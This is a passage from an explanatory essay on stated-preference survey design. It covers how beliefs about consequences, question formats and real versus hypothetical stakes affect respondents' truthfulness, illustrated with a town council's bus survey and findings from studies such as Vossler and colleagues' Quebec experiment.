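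For a windbreak 600 meters long with three rows of trees, mean willingness to pay was C$45.05 in the separate lottery and 32% higher, at C$59.63, in the survey. The three groups with real payments did not differ significantly from one another, even though one didn't know how the votes would be used. The survey group differed significantly from all three.

After voting, participants rated how strongly they believed public authorities would take their choices into account, on a six-step scale from "not at all" to "very strongly." In the survey group, 25 of the 55 chose "weakly" or lower. When the researchers excluded them, the answers of the other 30 no longer differed significantly from those of any paying group. Vossler and colleagues concluded that people can answer such surveys truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

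With only 30 people left, however, the lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence that the answers agree. The published coefficients imply that survey respondents would pay roughly C$64 for the same windbreak if they answered "weakly," C$56 if they answered "moderately" and C$47 if they answered "strongly." So the overstatement seems to shrink gradually as belief grows, and the figure for "moderately" is still noticeably above C$45. Only four people in the survey group chose "strongly," and one chose "very strongly."

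These beliefs were not randomly assigned either, so people who trust the authorities may care less about trees. If so, they should also have been willing to pay less in the groups with real payments, but there the belief had no significant relation to willingness to pay. This makes it more plausible that the belief itself affected the survey answers.

The survey did not say how the government would collect the money if it adopted a tree-planting policy, so some respondents may have doubted that they would ever pay the stated cost. This doubt may explain part of the gap. Vossler and colleagues think a compulsory payment might have brought the survey answers even closer to the real votes.

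The council's situation is closer to a case in Rhode Island that Carson and Groves describe. Officials there used a survey about water supply to help make policy, and a binding referendum followed. At a cost of $250, 48% of survey respondents were in favor, compared with 46% of voters in the referendum. This shows that an advisory survey can closely match a binding vote, but it is only one case, and Carson and Groves single it out because it comes so close to the conditions their theory requires.

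### Why telling people is often not enough

Everyone in the Quebec experiment heard that policymakers would see the results, but 100 of the 220 participants believed that the authorities would take their choices into account only weakly or not at all. Cannell's brochures on the uses of a health survey were no more successful in persuading people to work harder.

Rondeau and Vossler's (2024) review, *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs*, found that the information in a survey can significantly change how consequential people think the survey is, and that accounting for these beliefs can make the estimated values more valid. But most surveys don't use questions that reward truthful answers, and few studies check whether respondents hold the other beliefs that the theory requires.

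One of these is the belief that each question stands alone. If the council asks about six possible timetables, the nurse might reject one she likes in the hope of getting one she likes better. In *Information Scripts and the Incentive Compatibility of Discrete Choice Experiments*, Vossler, Keiser and colleagues (2025) tested whether short explanatory messages could prevent this in a survey about cleaner lakes and rivers in the American Midwest. A message encouraging people to consider each scenario in isolation improved construct validity, meaning that their answers varied more as economic theory predicts.

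Kabaya (2021), cited in *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs*, found that messages about influence and payment can also push answers in opposite directions. For example, if the council convinces the nurse that it will listen but not that she will have to pay, she has more reason to say yes to any improvement. If it then convinces her about the payment, she has more reason to say no. A change in answers after either message is therefore not evidence of greater accuracy.

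Researchers who worry about exaggerated answers sometimes remind people that the survey is hypothetical and that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. These reminders give a respondent reason to doubt an earlier statement that the council will use her answers. Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, point out that such techniques come from settings where answers have no consequences, whereas most survey respondents think that theirs have some. Johnston and colleagues advise against anything that explicitly makes a survey less consequential.

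Respondents' preferences may also affect whether they believe their answers count. A resident who badly wants the late bus may persuade himself that the council will listen, while one who hates the idea may dismiss the survey. Comparing believers with doubters would then largely mean comparing supporters with opponents. Vossler and colleagues found no sign of this in a statistical test of their Quebec data, but the test was weak because the survey group had only 55 people. It is safer to show the message to a random half of the respondents and compare everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't.

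### Respondents who expect the policy to fail

A resident can believe that the council will listen and that she will have to pay, and still doubt that the buses will come. Sun and Vásquez, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, worked out what she should do. If a policy that works is worth *v* to her, and she thinks it will fail with probability *q*, the most she should be willing to pay is

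(1 − *q*) × *v*

Suppose a late bus service is worth $60 a year to a nurse, but she sees a 40% chance that the town will collect the money and never run the buses. If she judges a gamble by its average outcome, she should pay at most $36. She would therefore turn down a charge of $40, even though she would gladly pay it for a bus she could count on.

Survey analysts often classify low answers from distrustful people as protests, and then drop or adjust them. Sun and Vásquez argue that these answers can be rational, and that making the survey more consequential won't raise them. For example, if a nurse is asked to pay for a bus that may not come, she has more reason to give a low answer when she thinks her answer matters.

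Sun and Vásquez propose measuring respondents' doubts about whether the policy will work by pairing the survey with an experiment. The experimenters offer a comparable good, set the chance of failure themselves, and estimate what people would pay if delivery were certain. Suppose that estimate averages $50, while the average answer in the survey is $35. If people's doubts are unrelated to how much they value the good, they think on average that the policy has a 70% chance of working. Even without that assumption, the $15 difference is the amount by which doubt lowers the average answer. Sun and Vásquez are still working on an application to real data, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in practice.

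The council's choice between the two figures should depend on whether the residents' doubts are justified. If its bus contractor is reliable, $50 is a better estimate of what residents would gain. But if the last two contractors went bankrupt, the doubts may be justified, and the other figure may be the better one to use.

### When influence feels like responsibility

Telling people that their answers count might also change which question they answer. The nurse may feel that she is now helping to govern the town, so she disregards her own late shifts and chooses the frequent bus because she thinks more of her neighbors would use it. Her answer is careful and sincere, but it isn't her own preference. If many residents do the same, the council learns what people think their neighbors want, and people know less about that than about what they want themselves.

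The Quebec experiment gives a rough idea of how common this is. Of the 52 people who might have to pay but didn't know the rule, 13 said they had considered how others might vote, compared with only one of the 55 people in the survey group. Vossler and colleagues asked the question to detect strategic voting, but they acknowledge that a yes could also reflect altruism or a concern for fairness. Either way, the effect was small. Most of the 13 said it had changed only one or two of their twelve votes, and the main results held when the researchers left such people out.

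The council can reduce the risk by asking respondents for their own preference. It could write, for example, "Please choose the timetable that you would rather have. Other residents are answering for themselves." For some subjects, such as protecting a forest, concern for other people may be a large part of what respondents prefer, and there is no reason to discourage it.

### Wording the statement and checking that people believe it

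Johnston and colleagues consider a consequential survey with a binding payment the most promising way to encourage truthful answers in advance. To make it consequential, they recommend telling people who is funding the survey and how the results will be shared. Carson and Groves add that prices should be plausible and that people need to know how the project would be carried out. For the bus survey, the statement could read:

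> The town council is paying for this survey. It will vote on the new bus service on June 10, after reviewing how many residents support it. The more support there is, the more likely the council is to adopt it, but the council makes the final decision. If it adopts the service, every household will pay $30 a year through its water bill. We will post the survey results and the council's decision on the town website by June 30.

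Every sentence in the statement has to be true. If the council has already signed a contract for the buses, it can't use this statement and should probably cancel the survey. The council also doesn't need to exaggerate, because admitting that the survey is only advisory doesn't weaken the incentive to answer truthfully, as long as more support makes adoption more likely. Telling residents that "your answer will decide" would be false, and many of them wouldn't believe it.

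The council should then ask whether people believed the statement. It should ask this after the main question because, as Johnston and colleagues warn, even small differences in earlier questions can affect later choices. A single question about influence is not enough. The Quebec participants rated whether the authorities would take their choices "into account," which could mean reading them or changing a decision because of them. A respondent may also reasonably think that the survey matters a great deal but that her own answer hardly matters. Rondeau and Vossler conclude that existing questions are hard to interpret and don't fully capture consequentiality.

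The council could ask about each part separately:

- How much difference would the new service make to you?
- How likely is it that the results of this survey will affect the council's decision?
- If the council adopts the service, how likely is it that your household will have to pay the $30?
- If the council adopts the service, how likely is it that the buses will run as described?

Before the survey begins, the council should decide how it will use the replies. It makes sense to report the result for all respondents and for those who believed the statement. If the two results are similar, the doubts probably matter little. If they differ, the council shouldn't simply discard the doubters' answers, because doubters are residents too and may want different things from the bus service.

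The council can test whether the statement works in a small trial, by giving it to a random half of the group and asking everyone the belief questions. If those who read it are no more convinced than the rest that their answers count, the council should rewrite the statement before sending out the full survey.

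## Choosing questions for which the truth is the best answer

A respondent who believes her answer counts has a reason to think about it, but she may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose late buses are worth $60 a year to the nurse, and she expects them to cost each household $40. The council asks residents to write down the most they would pay. If she thinks the council will add up the amounts and run the buses when the total is high enough, she should write $500. If she thinks it will bill each household for the amount it wrote, she should write much less than $60.

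In 1954 Paul Samuelson warned that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about what they want from public services. But Carson, Groves and Machina, in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), point out that the truthful answer to some questions is also the one that best serves the respondent's interests. Whether this is true of the council's question depends on its format, what it offers and who will have to pay.

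### One project, yes or no

The simplest truthful question describes one project at one price and asks for a yes or a no. Vossler and colleagues drew four conditions from the work of Carson and Groves that together make such a question incentive compatible:

1. The respondent cares about the outcome.
2. The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
3. People vote yes or no on a single project, and their votes affect nothing else.
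4. A yes never lowers the project's chance of going ahead, and at least sometimes raises it.

The proof is short. Let *P* be the chance that the project goes ahead, which may depend on the nurse's answer, and let *U* measure how well off she is with the project (after paying for it) or with the status quo. Her expected utility, meaning how well off she will be on average, is

*P* × *U*(project) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(status quo)

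If she gives the false answer instead of the true one, only *P* changes. Her expected utility therefore changes by

[*P*(false) − *P*(true)] × [*U*(project) − *U*(status quo)] ≤ 0

This can't be positive. If a respondent prefers the project, the second bracket is positive, and her false answer is a no, which can't raise the project's chance, so the first bracket is zero or negative. If she prefers the status quo, the second bracket is negative, and her false answer is a yes, which can't lower the project's chance, so the first bracket is zero or positive. In both cases she gains nothing by lying, however everyone else votes, so she doesn't need to guess what her neighbors will do.

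The buses are worth $60 to the nurse and cost her $40, so she is $20 better off if they run. If a yes raises the chance that they run by 0.001, a false no reduces her expected benefit by 0.001 × $20, or 2 cents. A neighbor who values the buses at only $30 would be $10 worse off with them, so a false yes would cost him 1 cent on average.

Two cents is too little to pay anyone for forty seconds of thought, but once a nurse taking the survey knows which answer is true, it is enough reason not to give a false one.

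### When a vote changes nothing

If the council will act on a simple majority and the other residents favor the buses by 300 to 99, the nurse's answer has no effect, and she loses nothing by lying. Economists therefore call the truth only *weakly* best, meaning it is never worse than a lie and sometimes better.

Suppose a proposal passes if more than 50% of residents say yes. All 400 residents dislike it, but each expects the other 399 to say yes. If they all say yes, the proposal passes, and no single resident could have stopped it by answering truthfully. Vossler and colleagues show that answering truthfully is strictly the best choice if every additional yes raises the project's chance of going ahead, at least slightly, and nobody is indifferent to the project. A council that promises to weigh the level of support therefore gives residents a stronger incentive to be truthful than one that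 promises to act on anything over 50%. The difference is probably small in practice, since few residents can be certain how everyone else will answer.

A more common problem is that people consider what may happen after the vote. In many American school districts, a board whose spending plan loses a referendum may propose a smaller one. A voter who prefers the first plan to nothing might still reject it because she would like the smaller plan even more. Carson, Groves and Machina also cite a survey about a national park in California's Mojave Desert, in which people's stated values depended on what they heard about whether another plan would follow if this one failed. If the council plans no second offer, it should tell residents.

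Even when all four conditions hold, respondents may truthfully answer about a different price from the one on the form. In a California survey, people who suspected that the state would collect a one-time tax for several years were willing to pay less than those who believed it would be collected only once.

### Offers to donate or buy later

The second condition fails when nobody has to pay, as when people promise donations to a new park and never make them. People who might want a new product have a similar reason to say they would buy it, because saying yes encourages the company to make it.

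In a donation survey, if yes is the best answer for anyone who might want the park, it is the best answer whether the park is large or small. Similar answers for both sizes then show only that people would like the choice of whether to donate, though they can be mistaken for evidence that people don't care how much they get for their money.

Customers have the opposite incentive when a product is already on sale. They don't need to persuade the company to make it, but they would like it to be cheaper, so they do best to appear more sensitive to price than they are. Carson and Groves use these two incentives to explain an old puzzle in market research, where surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products but make the buyers of existing ones look too price-sensitive.

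Real donations are a poor standard for judging promised ones, because people have a reason to give less than a park is worth to them and let others pay. Suppose a park is worth $30 to the average resident, who promises $50 but donates $10. The promise is $40 above the donation but only $20 above what the park is worth to the resident.

Asking people to choose between two versions of something can restore the incentive to be truthful. Carson, Groves and Machina give the example of a bar that serves one draft beer, a domestic brand at $1, and asks its customers whether they would rather have an imported one at $2. The bar will serve only one of them, so a customer who prefers the domestic beer at its price gains nothing by asking for the import. This works only if the bar asks people who drink draft beer there, since others have no stake in the answer. The owner also can't learn from the answers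 how many glasses customers will buy.

### Three or more options

Now suppose the council offers three timetables at the same price and adopts the one with the most support. The nurse values the late bus at $60, a more frequent daytime bus at $40, and an extra Sunday bus at nothing. She has heard that few people want the late bus and that the other two have about equal support.

If she ticks the late bus, she might raise its chance of winning by 1 in 100,000, which is worth at most 0.06 cents to her. If she ticks the frequent bus, she might raise its chance of beating the Sunday bus by 1 in 1,000, which is worth 4 cents. She therefore does best to tick the frequent bus, her second choice, to block the Sunday bus, which she likes least. The council will then assume the frequent bus is her favorite, and the late bus will look less popular than it is.

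No counting rule removes this problem entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can make truth the best answer for everyone in every situation only if one person's vote always decides the outcome. Carson, Groves and Machina conclude that only questions with two possible answers can be incentive compatible without assumptions about what people prefer. Many two-answer questions, including the donation question, are still not incentive compatible.

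In some situations, though, respondents do best to name their favorite. This is true when they have no idea how others will answer, because then they can't tell which options have no chance. It is also true when all but one of the options will be available. If a computer company plans to sell four of five possible models, and a customer would buy only one, she loses out only if the company drops her favorite, so she should vote for it. Most surveys probably fall between these cases, and economists can't say in general how strong a hunch about other people's answers has to be before someone gives up on her first choice.

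### Naming an amount

An open-ended question, which asks for the most a person would pay, seems to get the council exactly the number it wants. But the nurse's best answer depends on what she thinks the council will do with it. With a value of $60 and an expected cost of $40, she should write:

- a very large amount, if the council will compare the total with the total cost and charge everyone $40 regardless
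- less than $60, if people who write more will have to pay more
- $40, if the council only wants to know how many people value the buses at more than they cost, but might use high answers to shift the bill

Her neighbor, who values the buses at $30, should write zero in nearly all of these cases, because any positive amount might raise his chance of getting a bill he doesn't want.

Economists expected open-ended surveys to produce absurdly high amounts. Instead the surveys produced many zeros, and averages below those from yes-or-no questions. Carson, Groves and Machina think this is because hardly anyone believes that governments decide by adding up such amounts. Their explanation is plausible, but most of these surveys did not measure what respondents believed about this, and the same theory could have explained very high amounts equally well by assuming different beliefs. A simpler possibility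 is that the question is unfamiliar, because people are used to seeing a price and deciding whether to pay it. Many respondents in the early surveys wanted to know what the project would cost, struggled to name a figure, or refused to.

A *payment card* makes the task easier by listing amounts to choose from. Carson and Groves suggest that the list also makes people less sure of the real cost, which should usually bring low answers closer to the truth. They still expect the results to be somewhat too low, but they can't rule out that some people's answers will be too high.

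### Asking more than one question

Researchers often follow a yes-or-no question with another at a different price. If the nurse says yes at $40, the council asks about $55, and if she says no, it asks about $25. This narrows down her value considerably, but the change in price can also affect her answer. She may suspect that the council can provide the buses for $40, since it has just offered them at that price, and refuse to pay $55 even though they are worth $60 to her. Someone who refused $40 and then hears $25 may refuse again, hoping for a third offer, or may suspect that the cheaper service will be worse.

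Most of these suspicions make respondents more likely to say no. Surveys do get more noes to the follow-up question than the first answers would predict, and estimates that use both answers tend to be lower than those that use only the first.

Longer series have a similar problem. Suppose the council asks whether people prefer each of three new timetables to the present one, and plans to adopt whichever gets the most yeses. Even if the nurse prefers all three, she should say yes only to her favorite, so she is again choosing among several options.

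Vossler and colleagues worked out what would restore the incentive to be truthful when respondents know all the questions in advance. People must still care about the outcome, have to pay, and never hurt a project by saying yes to it. In addition:

- The authority can carry out at most one of the projects.
- The answer to each question affects the chance of only one project, and no other answer by that respondent affects that project's chance.
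- Each project in the survey matches exactly one policy that the authority might adopt, with the same features and the same cost.

The limit of one project matters because the value of a late bus depends on what else the town provides. If the council might also subsidize night taxis, the nurse can't say what the bus is worth to her without guessing whether she will get the taxis.

Under these conditions, the proof for a single question covers the whole series. Each false answer changes only the chances of its own project and of the status quo, so it adds a term like the one above, and none of these terms can be positive.

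One way to meet the conditions is to draw one question at random and act only on the answers to that one, as the researchers did in the Quebec tree-planting experiment. The nurse can then say yes to all three timetables, because a yes to one cannot reduce the chances of another. But it is hard to convince residents that only one question will count. Carson and Groves doubt that people will expect a government to ask twelve questions and ignore the answers to eleven. Vossler and colleagues are likewise not confident that respondents in an ordinary survey will see the questions as separate.

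### How little a yes reveals

A single yes-or-no question is much safer than the alternatives, but researchers still use other kinds of questions because a yes or no gives them very little information. When the nurse says yes at $40, the council learns that the buses are worth at least $40 to her, but not whether they are worth $41 or $400. To estimate an average, it has to ask different people about different prices, choose those prices well, and survey a lot of people.

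Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, cite a simulation by Vossler and Holladay in which about 125 open-ended answers gave as precise an average as 200 yes-or-no answers. If each response costs the council $7, the yes-or-no survey costs $1,400 and the open-ended survey costs $875.

That is a fairly small loss of precision in exchange for a truthful answer. Suppose 200 yes-or-no answers estimate the average value with a standard error of $5. If the simulation's ratio holds, 200 open-ended answers would reduce that to about $4. But if strategic answers shift the average by more than about $3, the open-ended estimate will typically be further from the truth. Surveying more people increases the open-ended question's disadvantage, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error from strategic answers.

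### Making other formats truthful

The council wouldn't have to choose between truth and detail if it could give people an incentive to answer the richer questions honestly. Vossler and Zawojska (2020), in *Behavioral Drivers or Economic Incentives?*, tested whether four question formats produce the same values when truth is the best answer in each. They presented the design and estimates at a conference in *Can Alternative Non-Market Value Elicitation Methods Reveal the Same Values?* (2018).

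The participants were 410 students at the University of Tennessee. They first earned between $15 and $25 by counting zeros in grids and turning words into numbers. Then, in groups of 16 to 24, they voted on whether to pay for planting 160 trees in the Mississippi River Valley. If more than half of a group voted yes, everyone in it had to pay. The students voted in one of four ways:

- **Single question (130 students).** They voted yes or no at one cost between $1 and $6.
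- **Two questions (92).** They voted again at a higher cost after a yes or a lower one after a no, and a random draw decided which vote counted.
- **Payment card (94).** They voted yes or no at every whole-dollar cost from $0 to $10, and a random draw picked the one that counted.
- **Open-ended (94).** They wrote down the highest cost at which they would still vote yes. The researchers then drew a cost at random and counted the answer as a yes if it was at least that high.

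The random draw gives students a reason to answer the open-ended question truthfully. A student who values the trees at $6 can't lower her bill by writing $3, because the draw sets the cost. Writing $3 would only turn her vote into a no if the cost were $4 or $5, when she would want the project to pass. If she writes $9, she may end up voting for the project at $8.

The formats gave similar results. At a cost of $4, for example, 50% voted yes on the single question, 51% with two questions, 41% on the payment card and 43% in the open-ended version. Average willingness to pay was about $3.94 with the single question and between 10 and 25 cents lower with the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Vossler and Zawojska conclude that psychological reactions to the format may not be the main reason the results of ordinary surveys differ so much.

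But the margin of error on each of those differences was about $1.30, a third of the average value. The experiment makes a very large effect of format unlikely but could easily have missed a 20% difference. Good incentives also didn't guarantee sensible votes. On the payment card, 17% of students voted against the trees even when the trees would cost nothing. Some of them may dislike tree-planting projects, but others probably weren't paying attention.

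Outside the laboratory, the results were more mixed. Vossler and Holladay (2018), in *Alternative value elicitation formats in contingent valuation*, worked out conditions under which open-ended questions and payment cards are incentive compatible, and applied them in a survey about flood protection for New York City. The average value from their redesigned open-ended question did not differ significantly from that of the yes-or-no question, but their redesigned payment card did not match it. A standard open-ended question gave significantly lower values, and fewer people thought their answers to it would have consequences. So better incentives seem to help with open-ended questions, but either other factors also matter or the payment card failed to convey the incentives.

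Complexity can also cause errors that have nothing to do with strategy. *From simple to complex* (Vossler and Zawojska, 2025) found that a single yes-or-no question and a series of them gave equal values. A series of choices among three options gave lower values, partly because the harder task led people to choose the status quo repeatedly. The value people placed on one project also depended on which other project appeared beside it. Most researchers in the field use a series of three-option questions, which in theory should provide more information, but these problems outweighed that benefit.

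For a single bus proposal, the council should ask one yes-or-no question with a compulsory charge. It should vary the price between respondents only if it might really adopt each price. If it has several proposals, it can ask a different random group of residents about each one, although people who know about the other proposals may still answer strategically. The council should consider an open-ended question with a random price only if it is willing to let a random draw set the real charge, and few councils would be.

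| Format | Answer that serves the respondent best | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question with compulsory payment | The truth | None from strategy |
| Choice between two versions of something the respondent uses | The truth | None from strategy, but it doesn't show how much people will use |
| Offer to donate or to buy a new product later | Yes, if she might want it | Too high |
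| Questions about the price of an existing product | Acting more price-sensitive than she is | Too low |
| One choice among three or more options | Her favorite among those that could win | Too little support for options that people expect to lose |
| Open-ended amount | High if the total decides, low if it sets her bill, zero if the project is worth less to her than it costs | Either way, but usually too low |
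| Payment card | Much as for an open-ended amount | Usually somewhat too low |
| Follow-up question at a second price | Often no, in the hope of the lower price | Usually too low |
| Series of yes-or-no questions | The truth if each answer affects only its own project, otherwise often yes only to her favorite | None from strategy if the questions are separate, otherwise either way |
| Open-ended amount with a randomly drawn price | The truth | None from strategy, if people understand and believe the rule |

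## Deciding whether real stakes are needed

Few councils would let a random draw set a real charge, and most surveys involve no charge, so respondents just say what they would pay or choose. Real stakes take money and time, so it matters how much they would change the answers. Without them, people usually overstate how much they would pay. For some other preferences, such as how patient people are, researchers have found little difference.

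### How much people overstate

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between answers given without real stakes and choices made with them. Economists often express it as a ratio. If people say they would pay an average of $12 for a mug, but pay an average of only $10 when they have to spend real money, the ratio is 1.2.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 83 such comparisons from 28 studies that used the same kind of question with and without real payment. The mean ratio was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. A few extreme results, including one ratio above 25, pull up the mean, so the median is a better guide to a typical study.

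People also seemed to exaggerate more when the amounts were larger. The simplest model in the meta-analysis predicts a real payment of $3.89 when people say they would pay $7.18, and $10.24 when they say $26.55. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artifact, because exaggeration itself raises the stated amounts.

More recent estimates vary too. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 462 observations from 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies. The overstatement was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers put a lot of effort into choosing.

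Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods, such as clean rivers, than about things they buy in shops. The difference was significant in some versions of their analysis but not in others. Any difference may come partly from the real payments, because donations tend to understate what a public project is worth to people.

The meta-analyses also differ on which questions work best. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers worked out a product's value from choices among several products than when they asked about its price directly. The two analyses grouped the methods differently, so their results don't quite contradict each other, but neither shows that a choice format removes the bias.

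With so much variation, a standard correction is risky. The U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration once proposed dividing stated values by two. Suppose a late bus is worth $40 a year to the average resident, and residents overstate this by 35%, as in the median comparison. The survey estimate will be $54, which is $14 too high, and halving it gives $27, which is $13 too low.

### Were the questions idle?

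Carson and Groves reject most of this evidence. In a typical test, one group makes a choice with real money, and another answers a question knowing that the answer will affect nothing. They call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that people expect to influence a decision.

The remaining evidence for hypothetical bias comes largely from surveys about donations and new products, where people say yes to keep an option open, as Carson and Groves's theory predicts. Carson and Groves therefore think it is a mistake to treat the bias as a general property of surveys.

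Surveys have done well in some comparisons. Polls taken shortly before elections and referendums usually predict the vote well. A meta-analysis by Carson and others compared survey values with values inferred from behavior, such as what people pay for houses in cleaner places. The two were highly correlated, and the survey values were slightly lower on average. However, as Murphy and colleagues note, values inferred from behavior also contain a lot of unexplained variation, so they are an unreliable standard for judging accuracy.

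Their cleanest example is the Rhode Island water survey, where the gap between the survey (48%) and the binding vote (46%) could easily be chance (*p* = 0.69). But the survey asked about several prices and the referendum tested only $250, so the vote could not have shown whether respondents greatly overstated their support at $500.

Carson and Groves are right that an idle question is a poor stand-in for a real survey, but whether a survey is idle depends on whether its respondents think their answers will matter. In the Quebec tree-planting experiment, the people who overstated most seemed to be those who doubted that the authorities would listen. A council whose residents doubt that it reads its surveys should therefore take the meta-analyses seriously.

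### Warning people about the bias

Researchers call their warnings about exaggerated answers *cheap talk scripts*. In a typical script, they tell respondents that more people say yes in surveys than in real votes, and ask them to answer as if the payment were real.

Penn and Hu combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) and found that such scripts reduced stated values by about 20% on average. The scripts worked better for public goods and when researchers also reminded people of their budgets.

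Lower answers are more accurate only if the original ones were too high. If residents overstate by 21%, a 20% cut brings the average to 97% of the true value, but if they don't overstate at all, the same cut makes the average 20% too low. Penn and Hu found that scripts had a stronger effect where the bias was larger, which is somewhat reassuring. It suggests that scripts do less damage where there is little to correct, though they may still do some.

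Carson and Groves ask why a warning script should have any effect. On a yes-or-no question with a compulsory payment, the truth is already the respondent's best answer, so a warning can change a thoughtful respondent's answer only by changing what she believes about the project or the payment.

A "hard" script says, in effect, that other people answer falsely. The nurse might think people regretted saying yes because the buses were bad, and say no herself. Or she might think other households found a way to avoid paying. She might then say no, because the service could run out of money, or yes, because she could perhaps avoid paying too. The council would see only that the share of yes answers had changed.

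A "soft" script asks people to check that they could afford the payment and to think about what else they would do with the money. This could improve answers by making people more careful. But it draws attention to the cost and leaves out the benefits, so it probably also makes them more cautious about paying.

With three or more options, a script can also encourage tactical answers. If the warning changes the nurse's guess about how others will answer, she may choose a timetable other than her favorite to stop the one she likes least from winning. Her favorite then looks less valuable than before, although her preferences haven't changed.

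One alternative is to emphasize that the survey matters. In a 2005 study by Bulte and colleagues, cited by Carson and Groves, this gave about the same average values as a warning script. Another is to ask people afterward how certain they are of their answers, so that researchers can count an uncertain yes as a no. In a meta-analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) found that both approaches significantly reduced the bias, as did warning scripts. For a council that intends to use its results, telling people so is the better choice, because it gives them a reason to answer well and doesn't suggest that their neighbors lie.

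### Patience and risk

The case for real stakes is weaker when economists measure patience or attitudes to risk. In a typical question about patience, people choose between $100 today and $120 in a year.

*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reviews the recent evidence before criticizing how researchers use it. A 2022 meta-analysis by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova found no significant difference in average patience between experiments with real and hypothetical rewards. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in field and online experiments in several countries, and found no significant difference in either the average or the spread of people's answers.

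An earlier study of risk by Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) used an equivalence test, which can show that any difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. Most tests can only fail to find a difference, which may just mean that the sample was too small. By the equivalence test, people made about the same number of safe choices whether or not the money was real.

Hackethal and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to 1,480 private investors, professional investors and students. Some, chosen at random, were paid according to their choices, while the others got a fixed fee. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the average choices of the two payment groups did not differ significantly. Both exceptions came from one fairly complicated task, in which students and professionals took slightly less risk when the money was real. Real stakes also didn't make people spend noticeably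 longer on their choices.

Unlike most questions about willingness to pay, a choice between $100 today and $120 in a year has no answer that is more admirable than the other, and respondents don't expect to gain anything by exaggerating. This may explain the results. By contrast, a person who says she would support a good cause can feel generous without spending any money. In an experiment by Ceccato and colleagues that Fitzgerald re-analyzed, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and they gave away over nine percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary.

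Older reviews also found that stakes often matter. In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth looked at 36 studies that compared real with hypothetical stakes, and in 26 of them the stakes changed the typical value of at least one outcome. So the newer findings support leaving out real money only for particular questions, mainly those about patience and risk.

### Imaginary money and real effort

Perhaps people can imagine a reward vividly enough to work for it. That would explain why real and hypothetical money so often give the same results in questions about patience and risk, since even the hypothetical versions mention amounts of money. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) tested this idea in *Real incentives really matter*, using a dull decoding task that let them measure how much work people did.

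Some participants earned real money for their output, some were told only what they would have earned, and others were told nothing about pay for output. People offered imaginary pay worked modestly more than those told nothing, but much less than those offered real pay. Enormous increases in the imaginary amounts didn't close the gap. A higher fixed fee made people work harder and respond more to imaginary rewards, but paying for output got the same effort for far less money.

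So when real and hypothetical stakes lead to the same answers, the more likely explanation is that the questions were easy, and people who knew what they wanted had no reason to say anything else. It is probably not that imaginary money motivates people as well as real money does. The same people might take less care over a question that needs ten minutes of reading. However, Drobner and colleagues measured how much people decoded, which is only indirect evidence about how carefully people would examine their own preferences.

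### Equal averages can hide different effects

Fitzgerald's objection concerns how researchers use the answers. Some only want an average, such as what residents would pay for a late bus. Others want to know what changes the answers, for instance whether a photograph of a heated bus shelter makes people willing to pay more. Evidence that stakes don't affect the average is little help in judging whether they change the photograph's effect.

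These invented figures show how far apart the two can be:

| Average willingness to pay | With real payment | Without real payment |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph | $20 | $15 |
| Photograph | $24 | $29 |
| Everyone | $22 | $22 |
| Effect of the photograph | $4 | $14 |

Without real payment, the photograph seems to be worth $10 more than it is, but a researcher who looked only at the overall averages would see no hypothetical bias.

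In general, let *D* be 1 for people who see the photograph and 0 for the rest, and let *S* be 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. An answer is then

*Y* = α + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃*DS* + error

The bias in the average is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who see the photograph, while the bias in the photograph's effect is β₃. In the table, β₂ is −5, β₃ is 10 and half the people see the photograph, so the bias in the average is −5 + 5 = 0, but the bias in the photograph's effect is 10. To estimate β₃, a researcher has to vary both the photograph and the stakes, which few studies do.

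The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If night workers answer the same way with and without stakes but other residents exaggerate, the survey will give a wrong estimate of how much more the late bus matters to night workers.

Fitzgerald's logic is sound, but his evidence that such distortions occur is thin. He found three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else:

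- In the experiment with the five euros, hypothetical stakes made people more generous. They also seemed to change the effect of describing the choice as giving rather than taking, but this estimate was very imprecise.
- In an experiment on buying yogurt, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when they didn't have to pay. The effect of shopping in a virtual-reality supermarket did not change significantly.
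- In an experiment on guessing numbers, guesses were about six points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, when there was no reward for accuracy. The pull of an irrelevant number shown beforehand was nearly the same.

All three experiments showed a clear bias in the average but no clear bias in the effect. A researcher who relies on equal averages should fear the reverse, that the averages match while the effects differ. The results might even suggest that a lack of real stakes distorts comparisons less than averages. But three experiments are too few to establish this, and it is hard to measure precisely how stakes change an effect. Fitzgerald's advice to keep real stakes where possible is a reasonable precaution.

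### Good incentives that people don't follow

Real stakes improve answers only if people respond to them as the designer intended. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a payment rule that economists regard as one of the best for learning what people believe.

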